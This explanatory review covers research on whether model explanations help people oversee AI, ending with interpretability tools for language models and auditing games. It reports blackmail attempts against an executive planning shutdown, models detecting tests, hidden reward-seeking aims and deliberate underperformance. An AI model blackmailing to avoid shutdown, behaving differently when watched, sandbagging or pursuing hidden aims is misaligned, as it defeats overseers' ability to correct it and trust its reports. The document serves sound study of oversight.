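One task was to spot an error in the training data. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the people with incomes above $50,000 with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Another task was to say whether raising one feature would increase a model's output. The researchers compared SHAP, LIME and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They then gave the same tasks to people recruited online, 20 for each type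 of information.

| Information | Data error, simulated user | Data error, people | Effect of a change, simulated user | Effect of a change, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The best explanation method depends on the question. SHAP contained everything needed to find the data error but hardly helped with determining the effect of a change, a task on which LIME was nearly perfect. Testing on only one of these tasks would have led to choosing the wrong method for the other.

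The simulation also showed that accuracy depends on how many cases an overseer sees. The figures for the data error come from 1,000 cases per model. With ten cases, the simulated user's accuracy with SHAP fell to 84 per cent, and with one case to 63.2 per cent. Someone who receives an explanation of only one decision would have little chance of noticing this fault.

A simulated user's failure is more informative than its success. If an algorithm can't find the answer after 1,000 training examples, a person with the same information probably can't either. Success shows only that the information is present, and people did far worse than the algorithm even with the best explanations. Chen and colleagues warn against using the algorithm's accuracy to predict human accuracy, or relying on small differences between methods.

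Screening can also reject explanations that would have helped. Guo and colleagues point out that warning people that a model is unreliable gives them little information about any one case but may help them make better use of what they already know. An algorithm without that knowledge would gain nothing from the warning. Comparisons with real users are therefore important. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) makes such a comparison for fraud detection, using an earlier study of people who do that work.

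### What newer tests changed

Guo and colleagues replace the trained algorithm with a calculation of the best result an ideal user could achieve with the given information, then compare that with what actual users achieve. This separates explanations that lack information from those whose information people fail to use.

One demonstration uses two text models, one trained on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. The user sees a list of the internal features that mattered most and has to say which kind of model she is facing. For an ideal user, the benefit stops growing after three features. The actual user gained only 2 percentage points in accuracy from three features and 4 from five, which means that much of the information went unused. Better training for users would probably help more than a longer list. However, the actual user was a language model, Qwen3-14B,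 standing in for a person.

*ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of human users to test explanations on a large scale. The language model is given explanations of a classifier and then predicts the classifier's answers to new cases. *ConSim* presents the results as an approximation that can justify a study with people but not replace one.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended this work in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and found that the simulated users often bypassed the explanations. The researchers chose test cases of which the classifier got about half wrong, so a simulated user that always gave the correct answer would agree with the classifier about 50 per cent of the time. On several datasets, language models that saw only the names of the categories reached more than 70 per cent, and adding explanations changed little. In one test on telling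 dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, the average score was 0.712 whether the explanation gave words such as "teeth" as signs of a dentist or words such as "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist.

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues show that these labels create a new loophole. They invented a dummy explanation that only names the category, for example by pairing "Class 1" with the word "surgeon". It beat every real method, even though it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a dummy in every test, using several language models, and choosing tasks that a language model can't solve from general knowledge. Their simulated users had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may behave differently.

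*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. In *XAI-Units* (2025), Lee, Wong and colleagues provide something similar for feature attributions. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand, because a trained network may solve a task differently from how its designers expect. Each network has one simple behaviour, such as letting one feature cancel another, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Using these networks, they found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

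Researchers who build a network by hand know its mechanism for certain, but more than one attribution may still be correct. As in the example of the graduate with a résumé gap, two methods can give different numbers for the same feature and both be right. An answer key that accepts only one of those numbers therefore tests whether a method uses a particular definition of importance.

*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for many possible shortcuts without starting from a specific suspicion. For each cue, it takes the texts that contain the cue but whose correct label is the opposite of what the cue suggests, and compares the classifier's answers on them with its answers on texts without the cue. Suppose a classifier calls 20 per cent of negative film reviews positive when they mention a famous director, but only 10 per cent when they don't. If the samples are large enough to rule out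 chance, the classifier probably relies on the name. *UNMASK* then tests the cue with altered texts, which takes more resources.

The audio study also used its method to search for shortcuts that were not specified in advance. The method clearly described three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the planted sound was wind. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. These results are more encouraging than those from 2022, but with only four faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

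### A worked test for a regression summary

An overseer can use planted faults to choose between summaries as well. The regulator in the lending example suspects that the lender counts a credit line in an applicant's favour, while she would count it against them. To find out which summary would reveal this, she could proceed as follows:

1. Train 100 clean models on different samples of past borrowers, with the scores she would want as the target.
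2. For each clean model, train a faulty twin on the same sample after adding 0.20 to the target score of everyone with a credit line. This moves the coefficient on the credit line from −0.10 to about +0.10.
3. Confirm that each twin learned the fault by comparing its scores for applicants who differ only in the credit line.
4. Calculate every candidate summary for all 200 models.
5. Raise an alarm if any coefficient in the summary is too far from the value she wants. She sets the margin beforehand, so that each coefficient triggers an alarm for about 5 per cent of clean models.

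The hit rate is the share of faulty models that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that trigger one. She should also repeat the test with a fault she doesn't suspect, such as a wrong weight on recent credit applications. The counts below are invented, on the assumption that the variables are unrelated and that the ten-variable summary includes past default, the credit line and recent applications.

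| Summary | Alarms per 100 models with a fault on the credit line | Alarms per 100 models with a fault on recent applications | Alarms per 100 clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit line | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten variables, same margin | 94 | 94 | 40 |
| Ten variables, wider margin | 69 | 69 | 5 |

The summary on past default is useless here because it flags faulty and clean models equally often. If the regulator chose by hit rate alone, it would pick the summary with ten variables and the same margin, which flags 40 per cent of clean models because each of the ten coefficients has its own 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

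Suppose she supervises 1,000 models and 100 of them have the fault on the credit line. Using the summary on the credit line, she finds 90 of these and flags 45 clean models, so two alarms in three are genuine. Using the ten-variable summary, she finds 94 and flags 360 clean models, so about one alarm in five is genuine. The ten-variable summary would help her find four more faulty models but lead to 315 more needless investigations.

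It is fairer to compare summaries at the same false-alarm rate. If she widens the margin until the ten-variable summary also flags only 5 per cent of clean models, its hit rate drops to 69 per cent, whether the fault is on the credit line or on recent applications. The summary on the credit line has a hit rate of 90 per cent for the fault she suspects, but does no better than chance for a fault on recent applications. At these rates, she should choose it only if she is more than about 75 per cent sure that any fault would be on the credit line and not on recent applications.

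The number of models limits how finely she can compare summaries. With 100 faulty models, a hit rate of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from 88 per cent. She should also plant smaller faults, since a summary that reveals a difference of 0.20 may not reveal one of 0.05. Because a hit shows only that she would notice the disagreement, she should separately calculate how much of her loss remains after she constrains the summary.

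Adebayo and colleagues limited their 2020 tests to faults that arise by accident, but a lender may hide a disagreement on purpose. The regulator can imitate this by asking a colleague to plant a fault without telling her where it is. If the colleague knows which ten variables she watches and plants it on an unrelated eleventh variable, every summary in the table will flag faulty models no more often than clean ones.

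## Whether people oversee better with explanations

A fixed rule can trigger an alarm from a summary, but someone who reviews a model's outputs one at a time has to judge which to overturn. She does this well if she overturns the wrong or unfair outputs and keeps the rest. An explanation may not help her even if it contains the information she needs, so researchers compare the judgements of people who see explanations with those of people who don't.

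### Sensitivity and response bias

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying how people review AI outputs with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from sound ones, from *response bias*, which is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. An accuracy figure mixes the two together.

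Researchers calculate both from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she overturns, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that she overturns. Let Z convert a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that Z(50%) is 0, Z(69%) is about 0.5 and Z(16%) is about −1. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

The sensitivity d′ measures how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones, and it is zero if she overturns both equally often. The *criterion* c measures her response bias, and a lower c means she needs less evidence before she intervenes.

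The figures below are invented.

| What the reviewer sees | Overturned per 100 wrong outputs | Overturned per 100 sound outputs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| An explanation that makes her suspicious | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| An explanation that helps her recognise errors | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The two explanations look equally good if we count only the errors caught. But the one that makes the reviewer suspicious only leads her to intervene more often, without helping her tell good outputs from bad. The extra interventions do the most harm when errors are rare, because most of the outputs she overturns are then sound. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she catches about 10 more of them and overturns about 140 more sound ones. That could be worthwhile if missing an error does more than 15 times as much harm as overturning a sound output. Even then,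 her employer might get the same result by telling her to intervene more often.

These calculations require agreement on which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before counting unfair outputs. Some unfairness also can't be seen in a single decision. Hiring model B gives a woman with a résumé gap and no degree a score of 0.2, and it gives a man with the same record the same score, so neither decision reveals the model's disparate impact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring fairness between groups as a task for people who look at many decisions together.

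### Readable models and their mistakes

Rudin argues for readable models partly because they let people find errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 participants. Members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or a black box. The researchers constrained the models to make identical predictions for the apartments in the experiment, so only the presentation differed. Every participant could see all eight features of each apartment.

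In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. They did this for ten ordinary apartments and then for two unusual ones that the model got badly wrong, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who saw a black box. The results were the same in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

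The harm did not recur in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the formula had kept people from noticing how odd the apartments were, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that flagged the unusual apartments as possible outliers. People who saw a formula again corrected the mistakes less well, but this difference disappeared among participants who got the message.

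Seeing a formula therefore doesn't always make people worse at catching mistakes, and a simple message can prevent the harm. But the experiments don't support the expectation that a readable model helps people catch its errors one prediction at a time. They didn't test the benefit Rudin saw in New York, where engineers found faults in the data by studying their own models at length.

### Explanations that reveal or hide discrimination

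People may react strongly to an explanation that mentions gender. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to predict occupations from short biographies with an AI system's help. Two groups received the same recommendations, but one group's explanations highlighted gendered words and the other's highlighted words relevant to the occupation. A third group saw no explanation.

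*When Should Humans Override AI?* (McCombs School of Business) reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw task-relevant words highlighted, because they suspected bias. Their overrides were no more accurate. If the system is right 80% of the time, and the additional overrides are equally likely whether it is right or wrong, then 80% of those overrides turn a right answer into a wrong one.

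The highlighted words also changed which errors people made. In a 2023 version of the paper, Schoeffer and colleagues report that gendered highlights reduced the disparities in error rates because people overrode recommendations that fitted a stereotype, whether or not they were correct. For example, people classed more women as professors. An overseer who looked only at the disparities might conclude that the explanation had helped people recognise biased recommendations.

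When the explanation highlighted only task-relevant words, people's decisions followed the stereotypes more closely. They classed more men as professors, even when the men were teachers, and the disparities grew. This should worry an overseer more than the needless overrides do, because a developer could make a stereotyped model look acceptable by showing that it relies on job-related words. A developer could also present a zero attribution for gender as evidence of equal treatment. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations are not a reliable way to make such decisions fairer.

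*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI advice, another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

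Every reviewer who received AI advice saw plus and minus signs, based on LIME, beside each of the applicants' characteristics. Reviewers given the generic model could see directly that being male counted in an applicant's favour. The researchers also told these reviewers that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who used the generic model followed its advice as readily as the other group followed the fair model's. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also made people less likely to choose Italians. Neither model fully determined people's choices, since even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

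The experiment can't show whether the plus and minus signs helped, because no group had AI advice without them. It does show that disclosing the discrimination and warning about it were not enough. Money may be one reason, since participants earned more if the person they chose performed well. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model than by making their own choices. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

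A reviewer may notice a problem and still not act on it. A bank employee who reviews the bank's model may share the bank's aims, and then she has little reason to intervene when an explanation shows the model departing from the regulator's aims. A regulator who relies on such reviewers should check what their employer rewards them for.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Newer work measures sensitivity and criterion directly. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether the words contained a particular theme. The task imitates a forensic analyst's search for a match. One group worked alone, and the others had help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time:

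- a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain the system was
- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations
- tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation

Each person did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. A hit means finding a theme that is present, and a false alarm means accepting one that isn't. The experiment therefore measures how advice changes people's standard of evidence, not how many of the system's errors they catch.

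Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who worked alone were cautious, with a criterion of 1.16. It was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. For people with tools but no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. For someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82, as in the explanation group, would raise the hit rate from 25 to 37 per cent. It would also raise the rate of false alarms, which in a forensic investigation would be false accusations, from 5 to 9 per cent.

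This supports Schoeffer and colleagues' earlier finding that an explanation can change what people do without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The explanation seems to have added to the recommendation's effect, although Benk and Miller compared each group only with the people who worked alone. They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but the evidence is weak because their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about such puzzles.

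*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece on a task they knew well. The teachers saw a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. In one version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

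When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average if they believed a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI system had. The difference is 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, in the researchers' regression, but only 14 per cent in the raw averages, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When the mark was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers believed it came from a colleague or an AI system.

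Older studies reach different conclusions about whether people trust algorithms too much or too little. In this experiment, this depended on the direction of the error, which earlier studies had not varied at random. Goulas et al. attribute more than half of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI system was. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers gave these ratings after marking the work and, on average, rated the AI system less favourably than the colleague.

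The experiment tested a label rather than an explanation, but it shows that making an answer easy to check doesn't ensure that people check it. Teachers had a list of correct answers, which was all they needed to check the mark, yet even those who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark corrected only a little over half of the three-point error.

### People who supervise software agents

Software agents are AI systems, such as Claude Code, that plan a task, use tools and change files on their own. Anyone supervising one has to judge a long series of actions as well as the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents at work, 12 of them daily. The study found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing what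 it produced.

The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found the agents' code hard to review, and some took test results as a guarantee that it was correct, although a test provides evidence only about the cases it covers. Because these were experienced developers at well-resourced firms, others may well have more trouble. However, the study included only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers.

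Another shortcut from the research on developers is to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). A plan is the agent's own explanation, and a supervisor can't rely on it without comparing it with the agent's actions. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than people can read them. They also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

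This position paper argues that supervising agents gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires. To prevent this, it recommends deliberate pauses in the agent's work, training in how to recognise fatigue, and rotating supervisors. The argument is plausible and extends a concern about industrial automation that Lisanne Bainbridge raised in 1983. But the paper does not test this claim, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. It also shares an author with the interview study, so the two are not fully independent.

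Neither work measures how many of an agent's errors people catch or how often they stop correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both, but with language models as the overseers. More detailed accounts of an assistant's steps did not make the models miss errors, but they raised the false-alarm rate from 58 to 96 per cent in the most susceptible model. People might react the opposite way, since a tired supervisor is more likely to skim a long account than to question every claim in it.

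### What makes an explanation useful

Explanations sometimes improve human judgement. In the 2022 experiment by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, LIME made people much better at saying how changing a feature would affect a model's output. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite work by Shang and colleagues in which counterfactual explanations improved decisions, and work by Kim and colleagues in which expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance on AI systems.

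Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring, which help explain the mixed results. The relevant evidence must be available to the overseer, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly.

LIME met the condition of availability in the 2022 experiment because it contained the answer to the question people faced. The highlighted words in the biographies showed what the AI system had relied on but didn't contain the answer. A reviewer who sees the word "she" highlighted still doesn't know whether the woman described is a professor or a teacher. The reviewer has a reason to distrust the system in general but can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. An explanation like this can therefore change the reviewer's criterion but can hardly improve their sensitivity.

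To help with individual decisions, an explanation should let the reviewer check the answer. A lender might explain that it refused an applicant because of two missed payments and point to both entries in his file. The reviewer could then look them up and might find that one belongs to somebody else. A statement that payment history contributed −0.15 to the score would give her nothing to look up. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that even language models needed to be shown what the evidence referred to. Their false alarms fell sharply when each piece of evidence was labelled with the option it described.

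The apartment experiments illustrate the condition that people must notice the evidence. Everyone had the floor area and the number of bathrooms, but people reading a formula paid less attention to them. The message about outliers helped because it directed people to the evidence. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of planted faults, warnings given alongside a concept test also helped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a benefit too. But a warning is not always enough, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed.

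Reading an explanation also takes time and attention. In a later analysis of their first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the eight-feature formula, the most detailed presentation, estimated prices less accurately than the others. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people with tools but no recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while people with only a recommendation took 28.9. Over eight continuous hours, that is about 590 decisions instead of 1,000. But the slower group's standard of evidence stayed close to that of people working alone, and their sensitivity improved the most between the two halves of the experiment. An employer might reasonably accept slower decisions when a false accusation would be serious, but not when reviewers are sorting routine applications.

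An employer could test whether an explanation helps its reviewers by running a small trial on past outputs, half of them wrong. The errors should run in both directions, because the Greek teachers treated harsh and lenient marks differently. One group of reviewers would see only the outputs, a second would also get a general warning that the model makes mistakes, and a third would get the explanation instead of the warning. The second group is needed because the explanation might help reviewers catch more errors only by making them more suspicious. If the warning increases both the errors caught and the correct outputs wrongly flagged as much as the explanation does, the explanation has only added reading time.

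If each group had 20 reviewers and each reviewer judged 50 wrong and 50 sound outputs, each group would supply 1,000 judgements of each kind. The standard error of the difference between two groups' hit rates would then be at least 2 percentage points when hit rates are near 50 per cent, and more if the reviewers differ much. The trial could detect a large benefit but could easily miss a change as small as the 4.5 points in the study of biographies.

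## Summaries of language models

An overseer can summarize a credit-scoring model by regressing its scores on five variables. This kind of projection needs a number for every case, a list of variables that every case has, and a population of cases to average over. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, takes in text and returns text, so it can't be summarized this way. One answer can't be subtracted from another, conversations have no common list of variables, and nobody knows in advance what users will ask.

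An overseer can still use regression if she scores the answers. For example, she could have a second model rate 10,000 answers for flattery and regress the ratings on the topic and the user's profession. But this describes only how much the model flatters, so she has to think of flattery first. Her prompts also have to bring out the behaviour. Some of the test models discussed below give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and treat everyone else normally. Prompts in which the user never mentions an employer probably wouldn't reveal this.

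Researchers have therefore tried to summarize what happens inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces an *activation*, a long list of numbers that later layers use. The methods below reduce activations to a list of features, a list of words or a few paragraphs of prose. Each result is a local explanation because it describes the model's activity on one prompt. To summarize the model, an overseer must combine results from many prompts.

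### Lists of features and words

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ.

Training adjusts the directions v, called features, so that the sum comes close to h while nearly all the weights a stay at zero. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts that give it the highest weights and works out what they have in common, such as criticism of governments. The overseer reads the labels of the features with the highest weights.

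The reader misses whatever the sum of the features fails to reproduce, and a wrong label can mislead her. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that these dictionaries also have unpredictable gaps. The lists of labels are also long. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues computed the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 prompts, which would make 50,000 labels if each prompt had 20 tokens. They had a language model discard the tokens whose features had no common theme. This shortens the list but could remove the one label that mattered. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves".

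In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces words directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts and calculate how a small change in a layer's activation at one token would change the final layer's activation there and at later tokens. The result is a matrix of derivatives.
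2. Average these matrices over tokens and prompts to get one matrix J for each layer.
3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

The words at the top of the list are ones the activation tends to make the model write, now or later, even if it doesn't write them this time. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence, but over successive layers the top of the list changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven".

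Averaging makes the list general but hides effects that vary with context. Suppose an activation raises the score of "refund" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so "refund" won't appear in the list, although the activation changes its score in every context. The J-lens also finds only concepts with one-token names, and it doesn't show how they relate. If a list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the overseer has to guess the connection. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unreadable.

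The words in the J-lens lists seem to reflect something the model uses. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 learns from fictional emails that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for such words from the activations, the model said it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. An overseer who saw only the original 180 runs would have thought the model slightly safer than it was. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that a list with no worrying words proves a model safe, because well-practised behaviour may bypass the activity that the J-lens detects.

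### Models that describe activations

Other methods train one language model to describe another's activations in sentences. With the *activation oracles* of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the overseer asks a question and gets an answer. She runs the target model on a prompt and copies some of its activations. She then inserts them into a second model, the oracle, at placeholder tokens next to a question such as "What is the secret word?" If v is a copied activation and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the oracle continues from

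h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about the instructions the target received, yes/no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle must reproduce the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The overseer can't see how the oracle reached its answer. The oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers confidently when it is guessing.

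Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use questions. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models, a describer that turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor R that turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the average of ‖h − R(z)‖² small. The measure of success is the share of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

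where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it returns every activation exactly. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary texts, which gave the descriptions a readable style, and then checked for hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so most of the information is probably in the plain meaning. But the descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. One description, for example, included a false claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a specific chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and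 claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

The descriptions can still lead researchers to flaws in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of one such conversation mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before anything in the prompt suggested one. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

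### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers often adapt an existing model by training it further, and an overseer may want to know only what the extra training changed. She can run both versions on the same prompt and summarize each, or subtract one version's activation from the other's and interpret the difference.

Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. In the prompt, a user said their pain had gone after they took either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The larger dose is a dangerous overdose. While the later version was still processing the user's message, its list of words included "safe" for the smaller dose and "dangerous" for the larger one. The earlier version's list included words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses.

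Karvonen and colleagues tried subtraction on six models they had trained to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the differences to an activation oracle with one general question, and an AI investigator used the answers to guess what had changed. The guesses averaged about 2 on a five-point scale, which meant naming the right subject, such as risky finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. An earlier method by Minder and colleagues did equally well but needed about 100 trial runs to tune. Both methods did only slightly better than questioning the models. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

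Subtraction removes everything the two versions share, including any fault the earlier one already had. The oracle also rescales each vector to a standard length (the division by ‖v‖ in the formula). Large and small changes in the same direction therefore produce identical inputs, so the overseer may learn what changed but not how much it changed.

### What a description adds to the input

A describing model can answer correctly without learning anything about the target. Suppose an activation comes from the sentence "The capital of France is", and the overseer asks which city the target is representing. If the describing model can recover the sentence from the activation, it can answer "Paris" from its own knowledge. The overseer could have got the same answer by reading the prompt.

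Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that earlier tests couldn't rule this out. The tests covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. A describing model trained with the method that activation oracles build on got 64 per cent right from the activations of a Llama model. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text also got 64 per cent. With a Ministral model, the text alone did better, at 68 per cent compared with 61. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. An ordinary model that saw only the reconstruction matched or beat the describing model on four of the six kinds of fact. The describing model may have used the target's internal state, but it didn't need to for these tests.

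To separate the two possibilities, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the describing model had never seen. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and used prompts that didn't state the answers. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by each person's name, the describing model named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. When they invented the countries and foods too, accuracy was zero for every attribute.

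They also reversed the test, teaching the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target. A faithful description would have contained none of these facts, but the describing model gave them as answers 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guesses wouldn't be based on the target either.

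Karvonen and colleagues reply with a more broadly trained oracle and their own version of the shuffled test. On open models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5 per cent before training to about 14 per cent after it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always guessing one of those values would be right 3 to 5 per cent of the time. The oracle had never seen the facts, so it must have got some of them from the activations.

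Their tests on secrets support the same conclusion. They used 20 models that gave hints about a secret word without stating it, and no prompt contained the word. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best previous method that examined internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. So a description can contain information that isn't in the prompt, but the oracle was wrong about roughly four secret words in five, so its answers are useful as leads rather than as evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the input as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and identifies problems in their standard training data.

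The same doubt applies to one of the most important uses of these descriptions, finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such suspicion in Opus 4.6 even when the model's own answers contained none. The signs were more common in safety tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. However, a describer that recovered the text and recognised a typical safety test would produce both patterns, whether or not the target suspected anything. A third check gives stronger evidence. The researchers altered the target's internal activity to make suspicion more or less likely, and the signs changed as predicted.

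Editing a description is another way to check it. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect, so the description must have captured something that influenced the answer. In a similar test on a rhyme, the edit worked only about half the time.

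An overseer can run a simpler check by giving an ordinary model the same prompt and question. If that model's answer is as good as the description, the description is no evidence about the target's internal state.

### Auditing games and AuditBench

Researchers have also tested these tools by planting faults in models, as they did with image classifiers. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues held an auditing game, in which teams investigate a model without knowing what the organisers have hidden in it. The model's hidden aim was to give the automated graders used in training what they supposedly favoured, such as chocolate in recipes, and it did this without telling users. Some teams could only query the model, while others could also examine its internals. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. With so few teams, differences in skill could have mattered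 as much as differences in access. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, querying alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

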